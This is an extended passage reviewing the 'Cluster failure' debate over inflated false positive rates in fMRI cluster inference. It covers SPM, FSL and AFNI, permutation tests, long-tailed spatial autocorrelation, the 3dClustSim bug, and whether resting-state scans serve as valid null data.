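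Cox and colleagues pick out one less extreme case from the 2016 results. It compares two groups of ten people at a CDT of 0.01, with timetable E2 and 6 mm of smoothing. AFNI reported a difference in about 30% of runs, SPM in about 20% and a permutation test in about 5%. The extent thresholds differed accordingly. AFNI's was about half of SPM's and a fifth of the permutation test's, so AFNI accepted clusters far smaller than those that the permutation test attributed to noise. (The packages' different rules for which voxels are neighbours explain only a small part of this gap.)

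Two-sample tests generally had lower error rates than one-sample tests. Eklund and colleagues suggest that this is because a difference between two groups is easier to approximate with a normal distribution. Cox and colleagues sorted the published results and found that, at a CDT of 0.001, two-sample tests with event timetables had error rates close to 5% in every package. With the 30-second blocks, however, switching from one group to two lowered the error rate much less.

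The effect of the timetable surprised Eklund and colleagues. They took it to mean that problems with noise over time in single scans also affect group analyses. Such noise is strongest in slow fluctuations, and a timetable of long blocks also varies slowly, so the two are easy to confuse. If everyone has the same timetable, the errors may not average out across people.

Smoothing also had a large effect, particularly in the simpler of FSL's two programs, and it made more difference with blocks than with events. Studying more people did not reliably lower error rates. In one FSL program and one AFNI program, error rates rose with group size, although random field theory should work better in larger groups.

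Using a stricter corrected p-value threshold removed fewer false positives than it should have. Eklund and colleagues lowered the threshold from 5% to 1% in 18,000 one-sample analyses at a CDT of 0.001. This should have cut the number of false positives to a fifth, but the number fell only to 69% of the original. The false positive rate therefore exceeded its nominal level by a larger factor at 1% than at 5%.

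The three packages' standard methods performed similarly overall, but the 2016 paper singled out AFNI for "particularly high" error rates and attributed them partly to a bug that AFNI's developers had fixed in May 2015. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, disagreed and repeated the two-sample tests on the Beijing scans with the buggy and fixed versions of the program. At a CDT of 0.01, the bug had added about 3 to 5 percentage points at the heaviest smoothing. At 0.001, it had added at most one or two. The bug was therefore not the main problem, contrary to newspaper stories that it had invalidated 15 years of research. The experiment was also a partial replication by people with good reason to look for mistakes in the original. With the bug fixed and more recent processing, they still described the error rates at 0.01 as "far too high".

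### Why FLAME1 looked safe

FSL's default program for group analysis, FLAME1, was the exception among the parametric methods. Its error rates for cluster inference were much lower, often below 5%, and at a CDT of 0.001 it was very conservative. The reason lies in how it estimates the variation in people's βs, which has two sources:

Var(β) = σ²_between + σ²_within

Here σ²_between is the variance of people's true responses, and σ²_within is the variance of the error in measuring one person's response. The simpler programs use ordinary least squares (OLS), which measures only the total spread of the βs. FLAME1 estimates the two variances separately and constrains σ²_between to be zero or greater.

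With an invented task, everybody's true response is zero, so σ²_between is zero too. An unrestricted estimate would fall sometimes above zero and sometimes below it, but FLAME1 doesn't allow negative values, so it can only err upward. On average, it therefore overestimates the variance and reports statistics that are too close to zero. Eklund and colleagues measured the variance of FLAME1's z-scores across 1,000 random comparisons and got 0.67 instead of the expected 1. They add that FLAME1 uses a conservative estimate of the degrees of freedom.

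A variance of 0.67 makes extreme z-scores much rarer. If the z-scores are otherwise normal, a CDT of 0.01 lets through only about 0.22% of noise voxels, and a CDT of 0.001 lets through about 0.008%. FLAME1 was in effect using a much stricter CDT than the analyst had set, and a stricter CDT also reduced the other programs' false positives.

This protection largely depends on the scans having no task. In an ordinary study, people respond to the task to different degrees, so σ²_between is well above zero and the cut-off rarely applies. Eklund and colleagues mention an earlier check with real task data, in which two groups had equal, nonzero responses and FLAME1's error rate was the same as that of FSL's OLS program. Real null data can therefore make a method look more accurate than it is if they differ from ordinary data in a way that affects the method. The low error rate from the resting scans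 can't be assumed for a study that uses FLAME1 with a CDT of 0.01.

### The permutation test

The researchers compared the parametric methods with a permutation test. For two groups, it works as follows:

1. Compare the groups at every voxel, apply the CDT and note the size of each cluster.
2. Shuffle the group labels, so that each person lands in one group or the other at random.
3. Repeat the comparison with the shuffled labels and record only the largest cluster in the brain.
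4. Do this 1,000 times.
5. Give each original cluster a corrected p-value equal to the share of shuffles that produced a larger one.

If the groups don't differ, the original labels are just another random arrangement, and the original largest cluster should be larger than 95% of the shuffled ones only 5% of the time. Shuffling the labels leaves each person's map intact, so the shuffled comparisons keep any correlation between distant voxels and any variation in smoothness across the brain. The test therefore doesn't need a formula for the autocorrelation function, and it works at any CDT.

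A permutation test does need exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a reasonable assumption for people, who are independent of one another, but it fails for successive images in a single scan, which are correlated. Adolf and colleagues simulated time series in which neighbouring time points had a correlation of 0.4. Shuffling single time points gave an error rate of 81%, while moving whole blocks of 20 points, which kept most of the correlation intact, gave 5.4%. In 2012, Eklund and his co-workers had tried to remove the correlation before shuffling, but their permutation test still found activity in 1% to 19% of scans.

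A one-sample test has no labels to shuffle, and reordering the people doesn't change the average β, so the permutation test flips signs instead. In each round it picks people at random, multiplies their entire maps by −1, computes the t-statistics and records the largest cluster. With 20 people there are 2^20, or about a million, patterns of signs. If there is no activity and the errors are symmetric around zero, a β of 0.3 should be as likely as a β of −0.3, so the flipped maps are as plausible as the real ones. If a few people have large positive values and most have small negative ones, flipping signs creates data unlike any that the study could have produced.

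In the two-sample tests, the permutation test held the error rate at about 5% in every setting, regardless of CDT or smoothing. It did less well in the one-sample tests, 60% of which Eklund and colleagues count as valid in the preprint. The failures mainly involved clusters in the Beijing scans with timetables B1 and E1. Asymmetric errors are one possible reason. *Cluster failure* nonetheless says in its abstract, without qualification, that permutation gives "nominal results" for clusters. That is accurate for comparisons between two groups, but it overstates how well permutation works for testing whether a single group shows activity.

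Cox and colleagues built a similar test into AFNI using different code, with 10,000 random rearrangements per analysis. In their two-sample tests on the Beijing scans, the error rates they plot stayed within the 3.65% to 6.35% interval for every timetable, smoothing level and CDT they tried, matching the first team's good result for two groups.

Permutation had been available for years, but it took a lot of computing. The preprint needed 384,000 permutation tests with 1,000 rearrangements each. The researchers estimated that FSL's own program would have taken 10 to 30 years. Eklund's software ran them in about 15 days on one desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. A single test now takes less than a minute on an ordinary computer, so computing time is a poor reason to avoid permutation in a simple group study. Cox and colleagues point out that permutation remains slow or difficult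 for complicated designs, such as those with missing data or several nested factors.

### The ten-voxel rule

Many researchers skipped corrected cluster tests and instead kept voxels with p < 0.001 in clusters of at least ten, a rule much like the one in the dead-salmon study. To measure this rule's error rate, Eklund and colleagues ran another 80,000 analyses, comparing groups of ten people from Beijing. With every program except FLAME1, the chance of finding at least one such cluster was between 50% and 90%.

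Ordinary noise is enough to explain this result. In the earlier worked example, with ideal Gaussian noise, a cluster at a CDT of 0.001 had to reach 147 voxels to be significant. By the same formulas, about 99% of noise images would contain a cluster of ten or more voxels.

Cox and colleagues object that the test took the ten-voxel rule out of its original setting. They trace the rule to a 2009 paper by Lieberman and Cunningham, who combined a ten-voxel minimum with a CDT of 0.005. Lieberman and Cunningham had checked this combination by simulation for a single group of 32 people, with voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm. Ten voxels of that size fill about 610 cubic millimetres. Eklund and colleagues used 2 mm voxels, and ten of those fill 80 cubic millimetres, about 1.3 times the volume of one original voxel.

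The objection is a fair defence of the original calculation, but it doesn't help the researchers who adopted the rule. Software often resamples images to a finer grid than the scanner's, so ten voxels cover less brain, and the resampling adds no information. A fixed number of voxels therefore can't give a stable error rate. Cox and colleagues agree, and write that they never endorsed the rule.

### "Up to 70%" and the typical case

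The 2016 paper drew wide attention with its statement that parametric methods could give false positives in up to 70% of analyses. Cox and colleagues complain that this was the worst of more than 3,000 results and greatly exaggerated the problem. They plotted all the paper's published error rates. Excluding FLAME1, most parametric results lay between 15% and 40% at a CDT of 0.01, and between 5% and 15% at 0.001.

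They also point out that the 2016 paper described parametric methods by their worst result and the permutation test by its usual one. The permutation test gave false positives in up to 40% of analyses. This criticism is correct. A reader who sees "up to 70%" next to "nominal results" will overestimate the gap between the methods, at least for one-sample tests.

Luck in drawing the groups can't have added much to the worst case, a rate of 70%. The highest of 3,000 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, but this one came from 1,000 runs, so its standard error is only about 1.4 percentage points. With those scans and settings, the software reported activity in most analyses of a task that nobody had performed. A corrected p-value is supposed to hold for each analysis, whatever its settings, so one clear failure is enough to show that it doesn't hold in general.

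The worst case is a poor guide to how often a typical study goes wrong. The ranges are better but still rough, because they describe the settings that Eklund and colleagues chose to test. The experiment gives equal weight to both CDTs and to all four timetables, but real studies don't use them equally often, as the survey by Woo and colleagues showed for the CDT. Someone judging a particular paper would do best to look up the error rate for similar settings, which is possible because the researchers released their results and code. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson welcomed the debate in *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017) and called such sharing "the way forward for fMRI".

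Even by the more favourable summary, the usual error rate at a CDT of 0.01 was three to eight times the nominal 5%. Flandin and Friston, who defend random field theory, accept that cluster inference is invalid "when, and only when" the threshold is low. The problem is much smaller at 0.001, and it nearly disappears with two groups and brief events. But many of the error rates that Cox and colleagues plot for 0.001 are above 6.35%, which is more than chance would explain if the test were valid at that threshold.

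## Why real noise produced larger clusters than the theory allowed

An explanation for these error rates must account for why cluster tests failed in all three packages while voxelwise tests did not, and why the excess of false positives was far larger at a CDT of 0.01 than at 0.001. *Cluster failure* points to the shape of the noise's autocorrelation function as the main cause. Other possible causes are uneven smoothness across the brain, a CDT too low for the theory, and a programming error in AFNI.

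### The long tail of the autocorrelation function

Eklund and colleagues measured the spatial autocorrelation function in 2015. They took 1,000 maps of the difference between two random groups of ten people, shifted each map by 1 to 20 mm along each of the three axes, correlated the shifted copies with the original, and averaged the results. The correlation roughly followed a squared exponential over short distances, but stayed well above that curve over longer distances in the maps from SPM, FSL and AFNI.

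Cox and colleagues saw the same tail in single scans, using the residuals from each person's regression. A mixture of two curves fitted it well:

h(r) = a · exp(−r² / (2b²)) + (1 − a) · exp(−r / c)

Here r is the distance between two points. The first term is the old Gaussian shape, and b sets its width. The second is an exponential decay, which falls much more slowly at long range, and c sets its rate. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each term contributes, so a = 1 gives the old model.

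*Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease*, a study of brain connectivity that used this model, reports a = 0.7233, b = 3.3899 mm and c = 12.1138 mm. With these values, the correlation drops to one half at a distance of 4.4 mm. The table compares this curve with a Gaussian that drops to one half at the same distance.

| Distance | Mixed model | Gaussian curve |
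|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 5 mm | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 15 mm | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 20 mm | 0.05 | 0.0000007 |

The tail also appears outside the study's data. UCSD's *AFNI Class Notes 12/15/17* (2017) give a = 0.87, b = 2.5 mm and c = 17.8 mm for an example scan. These values imply a correlation of 0.04 at 20 mm, where a matching Gaussian curve is again practically zero.

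Up to 5 mm the two curves in the table are hard to tell apart, so the packages' short-range estimates of smoothness contained almost no information about the tail. AFNI's old estimate was too small even as a measure of short-range smoothness, according to AFNI's *Outline of Dual Thresholding plus ETAC*. That can happen when a Gaussian curve is fitted to a single correlation. In the table, voxels 2 mm apart have a correlation of 0.84, and a Gaussian fitted to that value alone drops to one half at 4.0 mm instead of 4.4 mm.

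The tail of the correlation curve matters more at a CDT of 0.01 because the clusters are larger. For Gaussian noise that matches the table's last column, in a brain of 200,000 voxels of 2 mm, the random field formulas give an extent threshold of about 160 voxels at a CDT of 0.01 and 50 voxels at 0.001. If clusters of these sizes were balls, two random points inside one would be 7.0 mm apart on average in the larger ball and 4.7 mm apart in the smaller. Both curves give a correlation of 0.46 at 4.7 mm, but at 7.0 mm the mixed model gives 0.24 and the Gaussian curve 0.18. Real clusters are irregular and stretch further than balls, so this comparison probably understates the difference.

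To measure the effect on the extent threshold, Cox and colleagues ran 3dClustSim twice for each of the 198 people from Beijing, once with the mixed model and once with a Gaussian curve of the same width at half its height. The mixed model gave a much larger threshold at a CDT of 0.01. The two thresholds were far closer at 0.001, but still different enough to matter.

Heavy smoothing gave better results, which fits this explanation too. Smoothing with a Gaussian kernel mixes the kernel's shape into the noise, so heavy smoothing pulls the autocorrelation function towards a squared exponential, as Eklund and colleagues note. Flandin and Friston instead attribute the improvement to the theory's requirement that noise be smooth relative to the voxels. But in simulations by Hayasaka and Nichols, rough Gaussian noise made the cluster test conservative. A coarse grid should therefore have produced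 too few false clusters at light smoothing, whereas the real scans produced too many.

### The same tail in a sphere of water

Some of the long-range correlation comes from the scanner. In *Artefactual time-course correlations in echo-planar fMRI*, Kriegeskorte, Bodurka and Bandettini compared scans of a person resting with closed eyes to scans of a phantom, a test object, in this case a water-filled sphere. They plotted the correlation between two voxels' time series against the distance between the voxels.

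The plots for the brain and the water phantom looked surprisingly similar. In both, neighbouring voxels in the same slice had an average correlation between 0.4 and 0.6. The average dropped to about 0.2 within 6 mm and declined very slowly beyond 1 cm. It reached zero at about 8 cm in the phantom, but in the brain it levelled off at about 0.1 and stayed there to the longest distances plotted.

Water has no neurons, heartbeat or breathing, so the phantom's correlations must come from the equipment or the way the scanner builds its images. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest instability in the scanner as a source of the long-range part. They rule out the movement of water molecules, which drift about 0.016 mm during a measurement, less than a hundredth of a voxel's width. The correlation also depended on direction, which a squared exponential with one width for all directions can't describe.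 Neighbouring voxels had a correlation of about 0.42 along the axis in which the scanner reads out its signal, 0.15 along the other axis of the slice and 0.12 between slices.

The measurements are limited evidence about group studies. They describe the time series of one person and one spherical phantom, although the researchers had seen similar results on other scanners. A group test uses maps of β, and averaging over many people will cancel some scanner noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also warn that similar curves may have different causes, because real brain signals could fade with distance in much the same way. The phantom does show that an fMRI scanner can produce a long tail without any brain activity. Eklund and colleagues cited this result in 2018, when critics suspected that their false positives came from what people did while resting.

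### Smooth regions collect the false clusters

To test the assumption of equal smoothness, Eklund and colleagues made two kinds of map. The first counted how often each voxel fell inside a false cluster, over 10,000 random group comparisons at a CDT of 0.01. The second showed local smoothness. For every comparison they computed how steeply the difference map changed at each voxel,

roughness = √(gₓ² + g_y² + g_z²)

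where gₓ, g_y and g_z are the slopes along the three axes. They averaged the roughness over all comparisons and took its inverse as the smoothness.

The map of false clusters matched the map of noise smoothness. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain, where the noise was especially smooth. They were least common in white matter, where the noise was rougher than in grey matter. Cox and colleagues also found high smoothness in the neighbouring precuneus and in other parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active together when people rest. They note that breathing strongly affects the signal in these areas.

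The extra false clusters in smooth regions outnumber the ones missing from rough regions, because the chance of a large cluster rises steeply with smoothness. Suppose that in the worked example from the theory, where the noise had an FWHM of 5 voxels, half of the brain instead has an FWHM of 6 and the other half 4. By the same formulas, the familywise error rate becomes about 12% at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 and 8% at 0.001, and nearly all the false clusters lie in the smoother half.

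Uneven smoothness could therefore produce a good part of the excess, but the match between the two maps doesn't show how much it actually produced, because noise with a long tail would also form its largest clusters where it is smoothest. When Silver and colleagues adjusted for local smoothness in anatomical scans, this removed only a small part of the excess, though that result may not carry over to fMRI.

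### Was the threshold simply too low?

Flandin and Friston think the formulas failed because researchers used them at thresholds too low for the approximations to hold, a failure they call "well known". Their remedy is to keep SPM's default cluster-defining threshold of p = 0.001.

To support this, they reran part of the experiment with SPM12 and the Beijing scans. They compared two random groups of ten people a thousand times, using the four invented timetables and five levels of smoothing from 4 to 12 mm. They kept the voxels at 3 mm, close to the size at which the scanner recorded them, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled them to 2 mm. At a CDT of 0.001, the error rates were acceptable.

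The mathematical point is correct, but it doesn't explain the results at 0.01, because the same approximations at the same CDT were conservative on simulated Gaussian noise. AFNI's results fit the argument even less well, since 3dClustSim doesn't use the approximations, yet its error rates at 0.01 were about as high as SPM's. The excess false positives came from errors in the noise model, which affect the outcome more when the CDT is lenient.

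The rerun also tested a favourable case, the comparison of two groups, where error rates at 0.001 had been lowest in the original experiment. It left out single-group tests, whose failures Flandin and Friston attributed to using one timetable for everybody. The change in voxel size mattered too.

### Finer voxels, smaller p-values

Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, found that resampling images to smaller voxels changed the p-values in SPM12, when it should have left them roughly unchanged. They took resting-state scans of 47 people, recorded with voxels of 3 × 3 × 4 mm, and invented several block and event timetables. They analysed the same scans with the original voxels and with voxels of 3, 2 and 1 mm on each side.

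Smaller voxels produced smaller corrected p-values. In one analysis with 20-second blocks and 8 mm of smoothing, the p-value of one randomly chosen cluster per person fell on average to less than half its original size. The same trend appeared when all 47 people were pooled into one group. This probably happened because SPM's estimate of the smoothness fell as well. A lower smoothness estimate reduces the extent threshold, which makes the same cluster appear more significant.

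Robert Cox, who originally wrote AFNI, and Paul Taylor found that SPM's estimate of the FWHM fell by 0.96 mm on average when voxels shrank from 3 mm to 2 mm, and by 1.62 mm when they shrank from 3 mm to 1 mm (*Stability of Spatial Smoothness and Cluster-Size Threshold Estimates in FMRI using AFNI*, 2017). When they repeated the comparison in AFNI with scans of 78 other people, the estimate rose by about 0.4 mm between 3 mm and 1 mm voxels. The extent threshold averaged 810 cubic millimetres and grew by only about 50 cubic millimetres. The dependence on voxel size therefore comes from SPM's processing, although Cox and Taylor did not identify the step responsible.

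An error of 1 mm in estimated smoothness matters. In the worked example, the noise had an FWHM of 10 mm. If the software estimated 9 mm, the error rate at a CDT of 0.001 would be about 11%. So Flandin and Friston's good results with 3 mm voxels don't guarantee good results with 2 mm voxels, the default in both SPM and FSL. Mueller and colleagues also worry that a researcher could keep resampling until a cluster becomes significant.

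The error rates at 0.001 also cast doubt on the CDT as a complete remedy. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues compared parametric and permutation tests on single groups of 40 people at this CDT. The permutation test performed fairly well on the Beijing scans, while every parametric method they plotted in detail performed poorly, apart from FSL's very conservative FLAME1. Artefacts in the scans would affect both kinds of test, so the gap points to assumptions that only the parametric tests make about the shape and uniformity of the noise.

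### The bug in 3dClustSim

The error that newspapers focused on was in how 3dClustSim prepared its artificial noise. The program smoothed a grid of random numbers and then had to rescale them to a variance of 1. It smoothed as though the grid were surrounded by zeros, which shrank the values near the edge, and it included those values when it measured the variance.

This made the measured variance too low, so the rescaling made the noise in the middle of the grid slightly too strong. It also left the noise near the edges too weak to form clusters, which in effect shrank the volume that the simulation searched. Overall, the extent threshold came out too small. Eklund and colleagues found that the corrected program gave a threshold 15% higher for a smoothness of 8 mm.

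The bug was about 15 years old when tests of the packages uncovered it. The rerun by Cox and colleagues showed that it had added only a few percentage points to AFNI's error rates. SPM and FSL never used the affected program, so the bug can't explain their errors.

Eklund and colleagues saw a further weakness in AFNI's method of averaging the smoothness of individual scans. SPM and FSL estimate smoothness from the variation between people, which gave higher values. This part of the original explanation looks doubtful, because when Cox and colleagues tried both sources with the newer noise models, they were surprised to find that thresholds based on individual scans were generally more conservative.

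### Repairs as tests of the diagnosis

If the long tail caused the false clusters, giving the software a long-tailed noise model should remove them. AFNI's developers tried this. Their program now fits the parameters a, b and c to each person's residuals, and the researcher averages each parameter across the group. 3dClustSim then generates noise with that autocorrelation function (ACF) and counts clusters as before. According to AFNI's *3dFWHMx* help page, "real FMRI data does not actually have a Gaussian-shaped ACF".

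Cox and colleagues reran the two-group comparisons with the mixed model. At a CDT of 0.01, it lowered the error rates by much more than the bug fix had. At 0.001, where there was less to correct, the two changes helped about equally. Nothing else in the procedure had changed, so these reductions are good evidence that the tail was a cause. Many rates still stayed above 5%, especially with block timetables, which is equally good evidence that there were other causes. AFNI's developers recommend the mixed model only for a CDT of 0.002 or lower.

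Cox and colleagues found that slow fluctuations in the noise are smoother across space than fast ones, which partly explains the high false positive rates for block designs. A single curve fitted to all the residuals averages over both kinds of fluctuation. A design with long blocks picks out the slow ones, so its maps contain smoother noise than the model predicts. The researchers did not know how much of the difference between block and event designs this explains.

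Cox (2016), in a conference poster, called strong variation in smoothness "the second culprit". Blurring each part of the brain by a different amount, to make the noise equally smooth everywhere, brought only mixed improvement. A few months later, Cox (2017), in *Cluster-izing in AFNI*, also considered people whose data lay far from the rest of their group. These outliers distort the distribution of the t-statistics and explained another part of the excess, but not enough of it. Cox still suspected that uneven smoothness caused the rest.

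A more decisive test drops the noise model. AFNI's version of the permutation test reshuffles the residuals of the group analysis, which are what remains of each person's map after subtracting the group average. 3dClustSim then uses the resulting t-maps instead of artificial noise. The rest of the procedure stays the same, including the CDT and the single extent threshold for the whole brain.

With this one substitution, the error rates in the two-group tests were about 5%, even at a CDT of 0.01. This counts against the idea that a low CDT is invalid in itself. The randomised maps keep both the long tail and the uneven smoothness of the real data, so the test confirms that the noise model was at fault but doesn't show how much each feature contributed. The drawback is a larger extent threshold. Cox attributes this to the smoothest regions, whose large noise clusters determine the threshold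 for the whole brain. A modest real effect in a rougher region then has little chance of passing.

AFNI's developers designed another method for this, Equitable Thresholding and Clustering (ETAC). It also uses randomised data, but it gives each voxel its own extent threshold, which is higher where noise clusters tend to be large. It applies several CDTs and accepts a voxel that passes under any of them. Each CDT must therefore have an error rate well below 5% on its own. ETAC sets these individual rates equal and adjusts them until the combined rate reaches 5%.

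In the first trials of ETAC, Cox and colleagues combined CDTs of 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001 and compared groups of 20 people. All 16 combinations of task timing and smoothing gave error rates compatible with 5%. In further tests with one CDT at a time, ETAC produced too many false clusters in some single-group analyses at 0.01. A later version also combines several levels of smoothing, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one arbitrarily. Because ETAC changes several things at once, it is more useful for correcting the error rates than for testing why they were inflated.

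### Why stricter levels were less reliable

A researcher who distrusts a corrected p-value of 0.04 has reason to be cautious about one of 0.01 too, since moving from a nominal 5% to 1% in the previous experiment removed less than a third of the false positives. In the same 18,000 single-group analyses, Eklund and colleagues counted 88% as many false positives at 2.5% as at 5%, whereas a valid test would have produced half as many.

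In the formula for cluster sizes, the chance that a noise cluster reaches k voxels is exp(−β · k^(2/3)), where β is smaller in smoother noise. If the software's β is too large, the chance it calculates falls faster with k than the real chance does. A stricter significance level requires a larger k, so the software underestimates the real chance by a larger factor.

In the worked example, noise with an FWHM of 6 voxels that the software estimated as 5 produced an error rate of 15% at a CDT of 0.001 and a nominal rate of 5%. The same mistake produces 9.5% at a nominal 2.5% and 5.1% at a nominal 1%. Lowering the nominal rate therefore reduces the number of false positives, but the error rate grows from three times the nominal rate to nearly four and then five times. The next table compares these results with what Eklund and colleagues observed, with each entry showing the number of false positives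 relative to the number at 5%.

| Nominal rate | Valid test | Smoothness underestimated (worked example) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The observed counts fell much more slowly than a simple error in smoothness would predict. One possible reason is a long tail, which adds very large clusters that no single Gaussian width can reproduce. Another is artefacts, since these were tests of single groups on uncleaned scans, and a signal that many people share can produce a cluster strong enough to pass any of the three levels. The counts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

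By default, SPM and FSL run one-sided tests, which look only for increases in activity or only for decreases. Many researchers run one test in each direction without correcting for having run two, which roughly doubles their false positives. Chen and colleagues, a group that includes AFNI's developers, criticised this habit in 2018 and noted that the *Cluster failure* experiments had also used one-sided tests. Researchers should instead use a two-sided test, which in practice means testing each direction at 2.5%.

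Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Reply to Chen et al*, agreed that two-sided tests should be the default and measured their effect on the error rate. They compared two groups of 20 people from Beijing at a CDT of 0.001, with six timetables and four levels of smoothing. The permutation test's error rate stayed at about 5% whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. The parametric tests did worse when two-sided. Eklund and colleagues explain that it hardly matters if the software reports a p-value of 0.5 when the true value is 0.6, but a two-sided test needs accurate p-values at 0.025, and any inaccuracy there counts twice.

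With the ratio of 0.88 from the single-group tests, a one-sided error rate of 10% would become 8.8% in each direction and about 17% for the pair. This estimate is rough because the ratio may differ for two-group tests. The reply also kept the CDT at 0.001 in each direction, whereas Chen and colleagues had halved it to 0.0005 for two-sided tests. The stricter CDT would probably have offset some of the increase, because it leaves smaller clusters and reduces the long tail's influence.

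## Whether resting-state scans are a fair null

People lying in a scanner without a task still daydream, plan and worry, so the clusters that Eklund and colleagues counted as false positives might reflect real brain activity. If so, their error rates would measure that activity, and the software might be working properly.

Slotnick (2017) objected in *Resting-state fMRI data reflects default network activity rather than null data* that the false clusters had appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, part of the default mode network. He argued that the experiment had detected that network and that its results therefore "provide no basis to question the validity" of fMRI studies.

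But in a one-sample test, a region counted as a false positive only if its signal followed the invented timetable, and in the same direction in most people. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that only activity synchronised across people could do this. Activity in one person's default network might happen to rise during the invented task periods, but in another's it would be as likely to fall, so the average β would stay near zero.

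In a two-sample test, even synchronised activity isn't enough, because it would be present equally in both random groups.

Default-network activity adds noise to the analysis by making the signal rise and fall together across large areas of the brain, which the cluster formulas don't allow for. Nichols and colleagues argue that software for task studies has to handle this noise, because it is also present when people perform a task. They cite earlier work that found resting-state networks in the residuals of task scans. They also measured the spatial autocorrelation of task residuals and found the same long tail as in the resting scans.

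Eklund and colleagues' most direct evidence came from task data. They took a homogeneous group of people who had performed a real task, split it at random into two groups and compared them. The false positive rates were the same as with resting scans. They also cite similar evidence from anatomical scans, which contain no activity over time. In a 2018 study, Greve and Fischl used anatomical scans from the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project to compare groups on the thickness, area and volume of the cortex. The traditional simulation-based correction gave too many false positives in some settings, while a permutation test controlled them in every setting.

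### Slotnick's own check

Slotnick also ran his own test, for which he constructed null contrasts within each person. These are comparisons whose true value should be zero, such as the difference between two random halves of the same kind of trial. He tested the contrasts across people with a one-sample t-test and found no false positives.

This approach cancels out anything that affects both sides of the contrast equally, whether it is default-network activity or a scanner fault. But he used only one data set. A test with a 30% error rate still gives no false positive in 70% of analyses, so one clean result doesn't rule out a badly inflated rate. The resting-state experiment used 1,000 random draws for each combination of settings.

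Slotnick also calculated the extent threshold with a program from his own laboratory, so the result doesn't directly concern SPM, FSL or AFNI. Nichols and colleagues read the script and found that it smooths Gaussian noise with a Gaussian kernel, much as AFNI's 3dClustSim does. Slotnick had pointed out that the clusters in his simulations can take any shape, which is equally true of the other packages. His program also shares their doubtful assumption about how the correlation between two points declines with distance.

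The script may also be wrong to smooth with a Fourier transform, which treats opposite edges of the grid as neighbours. Noise at the left edge then resembles noise at the right edge, so the simulation effectively searches a smaller volume than the real analysis does. The bug in 3dClustSim had a similar effect.

Later in 2017 he published a rejoinder, *Cluster success: fMRI inferences for spatial extent have acceptable false-positive rates*. That claim is fair for some settings. The original experiment had also found rates close to 5% with two groups, brief events and a CDT of 0.001. The claim is much harder to defend at a CDT of 0.01, where even comparisons between random groups gave error rates several times too high.

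### One timetable for everybody

Flandin and Friston raised a more specific problem, which is that the original experiment used the same invented timetable for every subject. "Arguably, this was a mistake", they write, because any fluctuation the scans share can line up with the timetable and look like activation.

Suppose that person i's signal at some voxel is

y_i(t) = c(t) + e_i(t)

where c(t) is a fluctuation common to everybody and e_i(t) is that person's own noise. If x(t) is the regressor, shifted so that its average is zero, the estimated β is

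β_i = δ + individual error, with δ = Σ x(t)·c(t) / Σ x(t)²

Averaging over more people doesn't remove δ, because it is the same for everybody. The t-statistic centres on δ√n/s instead of zero, where s is the standard deviation across people. If δ is 0.3s, the centre is about 0.9 for ten people and 1.9 for 40. At a CDT of 0.01, roughly 8% of the affected voxels would pass with ten people and a third with 40, compared with 1% if δ were zero. Comparing two groups avoids the problem, since δ cancels in the subtraction.

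Flandin and Friston give the example of magnetic equilibration. When a scan starts, the signal takes several images to reach a steady level, and it settles in much the same way for everyone. They thought the problem was worst for E1, the timetable with a two-second event every eight seconds. They also pointed to the permutation test, which had produced too many false positives in some one-sample tests even though it uses no formula for the noise. They concluded that the scans contained a real, consistent effect and so did not work as a model of the null.

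Equilibration is an unlikely cause. Eklund and colleagues report that, according to the project's documentation, its organisers discarded the first five images of every scan, which covered the first 10 seconds of the Beijing scans and the first 15 seconds of the Cambridge scans.

The other early defence of resting-state scans was weaker. In their 2015 preprint, Eklund and colleagues argued that a trend or transient shared by all participants would cause false positives only with certain timetables, and least of all with E2, which had random durations. All the timetables gave too many false positives, so they ruled this explanation out. Nichols and colleagues later repeated the argument and called the rates for the four timetables comparable, although the preprint had reported that the choice of timetable significantly affected the rate. E2 also used the same random sequence for every participant,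 so a shared fluctuation could still correlate with it by chance. Answering the objection properly required timetables that differed between participants.

### A different timetable for each person

Eklund and colleagues ran this experiment for their 2018 follow-up. They added two timetables, E3 and E4, which also addressed complaints that the original event designs were unrealistic because they had only one task and very short rests. Each new timetable has two invented tasks, and the software tests whether the brain responds more strongly to one than to the other.

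For the Beijing scans, each of the two tasks had 13 events lasting 3 to 7 seconds, with 11 to 13 seconds of rest between events. The Cambridge version had 11 events per task and the Oulu version 13, all lasting 3 to 6 seconds. Everyone had the same sequence in E3, while in E4 the number of events was the same for everyone but their order and timing differed between people.

With E4, a common fluctuation c(t) gives each person a different δ, positive for some and negative for others, and these values tend to cancel in the group average. If a shared timetable had been the main cause of the false positives, the one-sample error rates should have fallen towards 5%.

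E3 gave false positive rates no lower than those of the original timetables, and the rates for E4 were "if anything worse", so shared timing can't explain most of the excess in the parametric tests. The researchers ran all six timetables through SPM, FSL and AFNI, with one group and with two, at four levels of smoothing and both CDTs. For AFNI they used the newer noise model with the long tail, and they reran the old timetables with it to make the comparison fair.

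### False activity near the large veins

To explain the failures of the one-sample permutation test, Eklund and colleagues tried six remedies. They transformed the data to reduce skew, because sign flipping assumes symmetric errors, and used robust regression to give people with outlying values less weight. They replaced sign flipping with a bootstrap, which resamples the data, and replaced one-sided tests with two-sided ones. They also changed the model for each person's scan, raising the number of head-movement regressors from 6 to 24 and, separately, adding the average signal of the whole brain. Some remedies brought the false-positive rate to 5% for some combinations of settings, but none did so for all of them.

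The researchers then mapped where the false clusters fell in 10,000 random one-sample tests of 20 people each. In the Beijing and Cambridge scans, the clusters were concentrated in the posterior cingulate and in frontal and parietal areas. The Oulu scans had more false clusters, in a more diffuse pattern that suggested a problem with veins.

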